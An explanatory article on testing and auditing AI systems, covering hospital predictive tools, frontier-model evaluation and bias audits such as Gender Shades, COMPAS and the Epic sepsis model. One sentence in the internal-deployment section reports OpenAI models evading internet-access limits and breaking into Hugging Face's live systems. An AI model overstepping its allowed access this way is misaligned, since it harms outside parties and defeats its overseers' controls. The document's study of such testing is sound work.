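# Pre-deployment testing and independent auditing of AI systems for safety and effectiveness

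## Who tests AI systems, for what, and at what point

Testers and auditors of AI systems check whether a system does what its maker says and whether it does harm, both before release and while people are using it. The systems range from software that ranks job applicants or scores patients to general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. Testers and auditors may work for the company that built the system, for a customer, or for neither.

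*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports from a national survey that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% the year before. Predictive AI here means software that sorts patients into classes or gives each one a risk score. Of the hospitals that used it, 80% got at least some of it from the company that supplies their electronic health records.

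A salesperson might offer a hospital a tool that reads patients' records every hour and warns nurses when someone is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She says the tool catches 80% of cases and was trained on records from twenty hospitals. The hospital's managers want to know whether to believe these claims, and whether the tool would be good enough if they were true.

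### Evaluation, verification and audit

An evaluation is a measurement of what a system can do or tends to do, whoever carries it out. For example, the hospital could evaluate the tool by running it on last year's records and counting how many of the patients who developed sepsis it would have flagged.

Verification means checking whether a developer's specific claim is true. For example, someone can ask to see the seller's training records to find out whether the data really came from twenty hospitals, without scoring any patients. The 80% figure also needs verifying, but the hospital's own count can't fully do that. A result of 60% on its own wards would be bad news for the hospital, but it wouldn't show that the seller lied, because the claim was about other patients.

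An audit is a structured review of a system or company against stated claims, rules or standards, ending in a reported conclusion. An auditor of the sepsis tool might repeat the measurements, check the seller's claims, read the nurses' instructions for responding to an alarm, and compare all of it with a written standard for clinical software. These definitions follow *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which uses "assessment" to cover both evaluation and verification. Because audits differ greatly in how much the auditor checks rather than takes on trust, the paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, a scale of how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

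### Who runs the test

The developer tests an AI system first and knows it better than anyone else. But the developer also decides whether the system is too risky to sell, and it loses money while it waits. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early, and to groupthink among people who have built something together.

A hospital that buys an AI tool has a reason to test it that the developer lacks, because its own patients are at risk. A tool trained on data from large city hospitals may do worse in a rural one with older patients and fewer blood tests. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* treats local evaluation as essential to establishing that a tool is safe and effective. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 82% of the hospitals using predictive AI said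 that they evaluated at least some of it for accuracy, and 74% for bias. Most of the rest said they did not know whether their hospital did so (15% for accuracy and 21% for bias), although the survey went to whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology. Only about half of the hospitals surveyed replied, and those may well be the more careful ones.

A third party is an assessor that neither built the system nor is buying it. A consulting firm that the seller of the sepsis tool hires to review it therefore counts as a third party, though it is hardly disinterested. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the convention from other industries: a company reviewing its own products is the first party, a customer or someone the customer hires is the second, and an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose is the third. Some papers use the term more narrowly.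 *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) puts the developer's contractors in the second group and keeps "third party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls hired reviewers "external" auditors and unhired ones third parties. Because usage varies, it helps to check who commissioned a "third-party audit" mentioned in a press release.

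*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes three ways outside assessors can contribute. They can confirm the developer's results, either by rerunning its tests or by checking whether the tests measure the right thing. For example, a quiz about microbes may reveal a general knowledge of microbiology but very little about the ability to make a weapon. Assessors can also apply their own methods, which includes trying to break the system's safeguards as a criminal would, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The report adds that outside work cannot replace internal testing, and it describes developers as choosing when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them, a choice the Forum's members have an obvious interest in keeping.

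### Whether it works and whether it is safe

Effectiveness is whether a system achieves its stated purpose for its users in the setting where they use it. Safety concerns the harm it may do. US medical-device law has a separate test for each. According to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2012), a device is effective if its use will produce "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the target population, and safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks. Both tests apply to the device's intended uses and conditions of use, and the manufacturer must supply the evidence.

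The sepsis tool could pass either test and fail the other. Suppose the 80% figure is right, but most of the warnings arrive after a doctor has ordered antibiotics. The tool would be safe but ineffective. Now suppose the warnings come early and patients on most wards do better, but the training records included few pregnant women, so the tool wrongly scores them as low-risk. Nurses on the maternity ward, who have come to rely on the tool, check on these patients less often. The tool helps many patients but endangers some others, and the average result for the whole hospital would still look like a success.

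In law, the safety and effectiveness tests are partly linked. The safety test weighs benefit against risk, so a device with no benefit can fail it even if the risk is small. If the late warnings also pulled nurses away from other patients, the first version of the tool would fail both tests.

### Narrow algorithms and frontier models

The sepsis tool is a narrow algorithm, meaning that it produces one kind of score for one purpose. Software that ranks job applicants or estimates whether a defendant will reoffend is also narrow. Testing such a system well can be difficult, but the tester knows what to test. The seller has stated a purpose, the hospital knows which patients the tool will score, and within days each patient has either developed sepsis or not.

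A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability at the time. Brundage and colleagues set the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art, so a model can leave the category without changing. Users decide what such a model is for. One person uses it to summarise a discharge letter, another to write tax software, another to look for a way into someone else's network. The developer cannot list every use in advance, let alone test each one, so a legal test based on intended use gives an assessor little guidance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* finds that recent policy proposals range from checks on simple systems in well-defined uses to tests of complex systems with many possible uses and harms.

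Frontier developers test for particular dangers. The Frontier Model Forum describes two steps. The developer first measures whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back release. The usual example is the ability to give substantial help with making a biological weapon. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers, and then tests whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This procedure can work only for dangers that someone has thought to test for.

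Many products combine the two kinds of system. If the hospital buys an assistant that runs on a frontier model and summarises patients' notes, it can compare the summaries with the notes, much as it would check the sepsis tool against its records. But it cannot realistically test the underlying model for everything else. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits of the frontier developer and separate checks in each high-risk setting where other companies build on its model.

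### When testing can happen

Testing can start during training. The seller of the sepsis tool would normally keep some patient records out of the training data and try the unfinished tool on them. Frontier developers test successive versions of a model, and Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on these repeated evaluations. Problems are easiest to fix at this point, but each result applies to a version that further training will change.

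The next opportunity for testing is internal deployment, when a developer uses a model within the company, often before public release. The sepsis tool has no real equivalent, since its seller has no patients. Frontier developers, however, use their newest models in their own research and operations. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that this use needs outside scrutiny because companies increasingly give their most capable models safety-critical tasks and use them to automate parts of AI research. A model can also do damage before any customer uses it. In an incident that outside evaluators investigated in July and August 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally got around limits on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

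Some testing now takes place before staff get to use a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review before internal deployment and monitoring of internal use afterwards. *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic set aside 24 hours for about a dozen parallel lines of testing before it made the model available in agentic tools, which let a model take actions as well as write text. The testers found no evidence that the model had coherent goals at odds with its developer's. They also missed its most concerning behaviours, which were found by other means, so either 24 hours was too short or the tests were the wrong ones.

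Third parties have mostly tested frontier models shortly before release. Charnock and colleagues note that these testers have mostly worked through an external interface, sending inputs and reading outputs. A typical example is the evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 by METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator. METR used the interface, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher to assess how far the model could carry out AI research. It recorded its observations on 23 September, and Anthropic released the model on 9 November. METR elsewhere calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early", which suggests that customers received a later one. Anthropic did not pay for the evaluation, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

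That summary appeared in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results at release. A system card mixes measurements with the developer's judgments about them. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low and said METR's findings were consistent with this rating. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Test results can also lead a developer to restrict a release. Anthropic decided against making Mythos Preview generally available after seeing how much more capable it was, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

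Testing before release reveals little about a system that keeps changing afterwards. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it and as people start using it differently. The FDA rule requires a well-controlled study to use a device "standardized in its composition or design and performance", which would be difficult with a constantly updated model. Even a tool that never changes can perform worse over time, because the mix of patients shifts or a ward starts ordering different blood tests. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 79% of hospitals using predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored it after introducing it, but only 58% did so for most or all of their models.

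### The main kinds of outside assessor

Academics and journalists often examine AI systems without help from the company involved. Raji and colleagues credit them, along with campaign groups and regulators, with exposing bias in software for hiring, tenant screening and criminal justice. By convention, though, much of this work does not count as auditing.

Commercial auditors, from the big accounting firms to small specialists, review companies under contract. They can expect more business from frontier developers, since six American companies have voluntarily promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

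Nonprofit evaluators such as METR concentrate on the dangerous abilities and behaviour of frontier models, usually by agreement with the developer.

Government institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test frontier models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding safety problems that developers then fixed in time. However, the institutes do not test every model. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute, the first time the company had excluded it from pre-release testing (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

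## Auditing algorithms that decide about people

Much of the outside testing by academics and journalists concerns narrow algorithms that make decisions about people, or that advise the official or manager who makes them. Outsiders can usually examine such an algorithm only once it is in use. That is late for the people already turned down, but it lets auditors study real decisions as well as the seller's claims.

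The auditor examines the algorithm's inputs, its outputs and, where records exist, what happened afterwards. Auditors usually check whether the algorithm treats groups, such as men and women, equally. Inputs and outputs are enough to show whether it selects one group more often, or treats two people differently when they differ only in their group. To find out whether it makes more mistakes about one group, the auditor also needs outcomes, such as which defendants the police arrested again.

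### How auditors get their data

The oldest method is the "audit study", which economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing, as Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) recount in *Auditing Algorithms*, an early guide to applying the method to software. Researchers have also used it to test employers, sending out pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, summarise the best-known study, in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Since the researchers controlled what each application contained, a difference in qualifications could not explain the gap.

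Sandvig and colleagues call the online version, in which programs pose as users, a sock puppet audit. A program might, for instance, open several hundred accounts on a job site, half of them with women's names, and record which adverts each account sees. The auditor controls what differs between the accounts, but she also deceives the operator and feeds it false data. In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues expected this to cause trouble under the site's terms of service and a US computer-crime law. They preferred to recruit people, paid or volunteer, to do the same thing by hand. As they read the law, this was safer than using a program, though they found the distinction absurd.

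An auditor can also collect what a site shows without posing as someone else. She might write a script that requests thousands of pages (scraping), or ask users to donate data such as search histories and screenshots. Donated data come from real people, but the donors have to be varied enough to reveal differences between groups, and many people will not want to share anything about their health or money. Neither method lets the auditor change one factor and hold the rest fixed, so if poorer users see worse job adverts, she may not be able to tell whether the cause is their income, their past searches or where they live.

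Auditors can look for discrimination by reading an algorithm's code, and regulators have sometimes made this possible. American Airlines' booking system, SABRE, favoured the airline's own flights, and in 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Modern systems are harder to read. Sandvig and colleagues point out that no line of code will state an intention to discriminate, and that expert programmers have disagreed in public about what a published part of Reddit's ranking code does. Discrimination may also come from the data. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites an internal Amazon recruiting tool that learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's" without an engineer having to write that rule.

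The operator's own records are often the richest source of evidence, and an auditor whom the operator hires can ask for them. Sandvig and colleagues left this route off their list because a company that is breaking the law is unlikely to volunteer the evidence. But a public body may have to release its records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters at the nonprofit news organisation made a public records request in Florida, a state with strong open-records laws, and obtained two years of risk scores from a county sheriff's office. They could then look up what each person did next. Fake profiles cannot supply that information, because a fictitious applicant has no later job performance to measure.

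### Comparing selection rates

Suppose an employer's software passes 50 of 100 men to the interview stage and 30 of 100 women. The impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, here 30% / 50% = 0.60. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination. The software would have to pass at least 40 women to reach 0.80.

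The impact ratio can be calculated without data on outcomes, so it is convenient for audits of hiring tools, such as those New York City has required since July 2023. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls equal selection rates "statistical parity". She considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predictions of crime.

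The ratio does not reflect how well qualified the applicants were. It is also unreliable for small numbers. Selecting 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men gives 0.60 as well, but selecting two more women would raise it to 1.00. The same percentage-point gap can also produce very different ratios, depending on how selective the employer is. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, the callback rate was about 6.5% for Black names, about 3.2 percentage points lower than for white names, so the ratio was about 0.67. If the rates had been 90% and 93.2%, the ratio would have been 0.97.

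### Errors that an average hides

Selection rates don't measure errors, and an overall error rate can hide a product's poor performance for a particular group. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that classify people in photographs as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold these products to developers, who could build them into other software.

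Existing test collections were of little use, because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers split the scale into a lighter and a darker half. They ran the test in April and May 2017. These are the shares of people whose gender each product got wrong:

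| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Splitting the results by skin type alone or by gender alone would have understated the problem. Face++, for instance, did very well on darker-skinned men and badly only on darker-skinned women.

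The overall error rate depends heavily on who is in the test. In IJB-A, a US government collection, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. At the error rates in the table, IBM's product would have had an overall error rate of about 5% on that mix of faces instead of 12%, and a buyer would have had little reason to look further.

Another possible explanation was that the African parliaments published worse photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African pictures, which had consistent lighting and poses and included people of both skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified the gender of 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in these pictures and made no mistakes on anyone else. Picture quality is therefore an unlikely cause, though the researchers say skin colour itself may not be the cause either. The products' training data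 may have lacked certain face shapes or hairstyles more common among darker-skinned women. The study also used official portraits, which are easy to classify, so the products would probably have done worse on ordinary snapshots. It tested only whether the products could classify gender, not whether they could identify people.

### COMPAS and two meanings of a fair score

COMPAS is a questionnaire-based score, sold by the company Northpointe, that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, officials used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica matched the scores of people assessed there in 2013 and 2014 with public criminal records, and counted anyone arrested for a new offence within two years as a reoffender. The reporters treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Their matching, by name and date of birth, was wrong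 in nearly 4% of the cases they checked. The final comparison covered 7,214 people, including these:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

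The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the algorithm flags. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 805 as higher risk, or 45%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the algorithm fails to flag. COMPAS failed to flag 532 of the 1,901 Black defendants who were rearrested, or 28%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. Of the 2,174 Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged, 1,369 were rearrested, or 63%.

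ProPublica concluded in 2016 that the score was biased. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labelled higher risk, while white reoffenders were more likely than Black reoffenders to have been labelled low risk. Northpointe reanalysed the data, and *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company based its argument on predictive value, since a higher-risk label meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants. ProPublica agreed that about 60% of the people with that label in each group went on to commit new crimes, but objected that the types of error differed by race.

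Both sides' numbers were right. Chouldechova showed that this was possible because the base rate, p, which is how common the outcome is in a group, differed between the two groups. In ProPublica's data, it was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

Take a group of N people. Then pN of them will reoffend, and the algorithm correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying these gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

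FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose an algorithm has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people will reoffend, and the algorithm flags 300 of them. Since only 60% of its flags are correct, it must flag 500 people, including 200 of the 500 who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group the base rate is 40%. The algorithm correctly flags 240 of the 400 reoffenders and wrongly flags 160 of the other 600 people, a false positive rate of 27%. The score works equally well in both groups by Northpointe's measure, but a person who will not reoffend is one and a half times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

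Flagging 240 of the 600 in the second group instead of 160 would equalise the false positive rates. But then only half of the flags in that group would be correct, and a judge would need to know which group a defendant belonged to in order to interpret a flag. As long as base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, a tool with equal predictive value across groups cannot also have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Some critics thought that ProPublica had set the cutoff for "higher risk" too low, but Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained at a stricter one.

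Which measure matters more depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Suppose a judge adds a year to the sentence of everyone rated higher risk. By Chouldechova's reasoning, among people who would not have been rearrested, Black defendants would serve about eleven weeks more on average than white defendants. If a high score brought help instead, such as drug treatment, the people the algorithm missed would have the stronger complaint. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and her formula cannot be used to decide which error is worse.

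The base rates are questionable because they count arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, the data exaggerate the difference between the groups. They also overstate the score's predictive value for Black defendants, since some of the "correct" flags would reflect policing.

ProPublica's data also contained a plain mistake, which Barenstein (2019) reported in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had been followed for two years. ProPublica dropped these people if they had not been rearrested but kept them if they had, which left 998 too many reoffenders in the data. Without them, the base rates fall to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white ones, and PPV falls to 55% and 49%. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who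 were not rearrested. The central finding therefore survived, but the score appeared to predict rearrest less well than either side had thought. Northpointe also missed the mistake when it reanalysed the data. Barenstein could find it because ProPublica had published its dataset.

### When the score predicts the wrong thing

An error rate is only as reliable as the recorded outcomes against which predictions are checked. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed.

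The two differ because less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. For example, one person with diabetes might see a specialist every month, while another who is equally ill cannot get time off work, rarely sees a doctor and so costs less. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will give the second patient a lower score, although she may need the extra help more.

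An audit that only compared predicted costs with actual costs could have passed this algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues instead compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score, and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

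This is a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. The auditors could detect it because they had data on patients' health as well as their costs. Auditors cannot make the same check on COMPAS because nobody has a record of the crimes that never led to an arrest.

### Whether publication changes products

Publishing an audit can embarrass a company into fixing its product, or the company can dispute the result, as Northpointe did. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018 to see what had changed. Within seven months of the original audit, all three companies it named had released new versions. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by between 5.7 and 8.3 points. Microsoft had almost closed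 the gap between the groups it served best and worst, while IBM's gap was still about 17 points.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified the gender of 31% of darker-skinned women, and the product of Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 23%. Amazon's error rate was close to those of IBM and Face++ before the audit, which suggests that the whole industry had not been improving anyway. This does not prove that the publicity caused the changes, since nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and the named companies may already have been preparing new versions. Still, the audit is a likely cause, given the timing and size of the improvement for darker-skinned women.

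The companies also had an easier problem to fix than Northpointe. They could reduce errors for darker-skinned women without making the product worse for other people, and their overall error rates fell too. Northpointe had based its defence on equal predictive value, and it could not have equalised its error rates without giving that up, unless its predictions became close to perfect.

When an auditor repeats the same test, a company can improve on the published measure without fixing related faults. The three companies had not received the photographs between the two audits, so they could not train on them. But they knew which groups and which task the auditors would examine, and getting better at guessing gender may not make a system better at recognising faces.

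### Language models that screen job applicants

Employers can now use general-purpose language models to read applications, and auditors have adapted the matched-application method to test these models. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software to most of the largest US companies, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

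Gao and colleagues tested fourteen language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job adverts and made up four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

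Only the pairs that got different answers can reveal bias. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model in the study, gave different answers for 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs, favouring the white applicant in 953 and the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.1% of the total, so white names had an advantage of 2.1 percentage points. A large field experiment found a slightly smaller advantage, 1.6 points, among human recruiters at Fortune 500 companies.

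Of the thirteen newer models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training to make models behave well first pushed them past neutrality and then closer to it. They did not test that explanation, and their claim that the bias reversed between generations rests on a single model from 2023.

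How large the bias appears depends on the measure. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 92% of the white applicants and 90% of the Black ones, an impact ratio of 0.98, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. But it rejected about 10% of the Black applicants and 8% of the white ones, so a Black applicant was about a quarter more likely to be rejected. The only result in the study that falls below four-fifths is from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, which accepted about 28% of women and 22% of men, a ratio of 0.79. An auditor who calculated only impact ratios would have passed every other model, including several with a bias far too consistent to be chance.

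In some ways a language model is much easier to audit than an employer. Sandvig and colleagues admit that traditional audit studies waste the time of innocent people who respond to fake applications. Gao and colleagues could give each model 48,048 applications without taking up recruiters' time, and could repeat the test on a new model as soon as it came out.

It is harder to know which hiring tools the result applies to. A general-purpose model becomes a hiring tool only when an employer or software company writes instructions for it, decides what information to give it and chooses how to use its answers. Gao and colleagues used one set of instructions throughout and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offered it. A product that has the same model reason at length before ranking a hundred candidates could behave quite differently.

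The wording of a job advert can affect which candidates a model favours. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports an audit of several models whose weights anyone can download. When adverts used inclusive language, some models favoured non-white candidates over white ones. When adverts used coded language about cultural fit, some models disadvantaged non-white candidates. Gender bias depended on whether the advert stressed qualities such as assertiveness or caring for others. The researchers told the models each candidate's group outright, which real applications seldom do, so the effects may be weaker in practice. But a model could still pass an audit with one employer's adverts and fail with another's.

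These experiments also cannot show which of the invented applicants would have done the job well, so an auditor can compare selection rates but cannot calculate a false positive rate or a predictive value. An employer could partly fill this gap by tracking the performance of the people it hires, though it will rarely learn how the rejected applicants would have performed. It can at least test matched applications on its own combination of model, instructions and job adverts, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

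## Testing whether a system works

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) observes that audits of hiring tools concentrate on the four-fifths rule and rarely test whether the tools' predictions are valid. It adds that critics and policymakers often worry about what AI will do if it works too well and forget to check that it works at all. A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms, and the paper argues that it should not be on the market.

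"Working" is hard to define. A product could meet every claim its seller makes and still not solve the buyer's problem, because the seller promised too little. Defining it as "fit for its intended use" doesn't help if the intended use is impossible. Raji and colleagues therefore catalogued failures. They searched a database of more than 800 AI controversies, which journalists had helped to compile, and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology reportedly caused harm. The collection shows many ways that AI systems fail, but it can't show how common failures are, since a system that works seldom makes the news.

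### Four kinds of failure

Some tasks are impossible. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that they said could infer criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". A face does not reveal whether someone will commit a crime, so better engineering would not have helped. Such software might still score well in a test, because if its examples of criminals are police photographs, it can learn what sort of people the police arrest.

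Other systems fail at achievable tasks because their developers make mistakes. In 2011 Idaho set out to build a formula for limiting the help that people with developmental and intellectual disabilities received from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The state's historical records were so full of errors that the builders threw out two-thirds of them and based the formula on the rest. When some people's allowances fell sharply, the state refused to explain the calculation and called it a trade secret. The flaws came out only when a court, in a class action, ordered the state to disclose the formula.

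A system can also pass its tests but fail when people use it in ways its designers did not plan for. In one year, police in Las Vegas used "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches. This greatly increased the risk of identifying the wrong person, which a test on clear portraits would not have predicted.

Finally, sellers can misdescribe what a product does. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of Congress with a database of mugshots, and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should accept only matches with at least 95% or 99% confidence. But the default threshold was lower, Amazon had promoted the product with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and at least one police customer said it did not know it should change the default.

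These cases also suggest why systems that don't work get released. The seller makes money from the release, the buyer often can't check the product, and the people it harms are usually neither the seller nor the buyer. In 2015 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat English exams on behalf of visa applicants. It labelled 97% of UK tests "suspicious", which should have raised doubts about the method. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check the results and did not ask an expert at that stage, but it began cancelling visas. Even a failed test may not stop a project. Raji and colleagues cite a facial recognition pilot by New York's transit authority that went ahead after a reported error rate of 100%.

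### The Epic sepsis model

The sepsis tool in the earlier examples is invented, but hundreds of hospitals have adopted a real one. Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic developed it from the records of more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

The University of Michigan's hospital system had a licence for the model, but no independent group had tested it. In a study published in 2021, researchers there ran it on the records of 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63,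 below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's information sheet, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

In its own analysis, Epic had used hospital bills to decide which patients had sepsis, and it counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could do well in Epic's analysis by recognising patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition instead and left out scores that came too late to be useful. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

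With alerts set to go off at a score of 6, the results were as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or 67%, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. It could have most helped the patients who did not get antibiotics in time. The trade magazine Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients the model missed received timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves about 680 who did not. The model flagged another 183 patients whose antibiotics were late, or about a fifth of the roughly 870 patients treated late.

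Epic disputed the study's conclusions. A spokesperson said the model had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, and cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina in which its use was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Deaths are a more important measure than AUC, but an association does not show that the alerts caused the reduction. Epic also objected that the Michigan researchers had set the alert threshold low, which would produce more false alarms. That is true, but with a higher threshold the model would have missed even more than the 67% of cases it missed in the study.

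### Why most alerts were false

Only 843 of the 6,971 alerts were correct, a positive predictive value of 12%. A nurse would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours, nurses responding to every high score would have had to make 109 checks.

This follows from three numbers. Prevalence, the medical term for a base rate, was 6.6%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the test flags, here 843 of 2,552, or 33%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves alone, here 29,775 of 35,903, or 83%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is then

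PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In 1,000 hospital stays, 66 patients have sepsis and the model flags 22 of them. It also flags 159 of the 934 patients without sepsis (17%), so 12% of its 181 alerts are correct.

Even if the model caught 80% of cases, as the invented salesperson promised, there would be 53 correct alerts and still 159 false ones, so three-quarters of the alerts would be wrong. The number of false alarms depends mainly on specificity, because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 14 to 1. On a ward where 30% of patients had sepsis, the original model's alerts would be right 45% of the time. A hospital should therefore be wary of a predictive value that the seller measured on sicker patients.

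### What has happened to the model since

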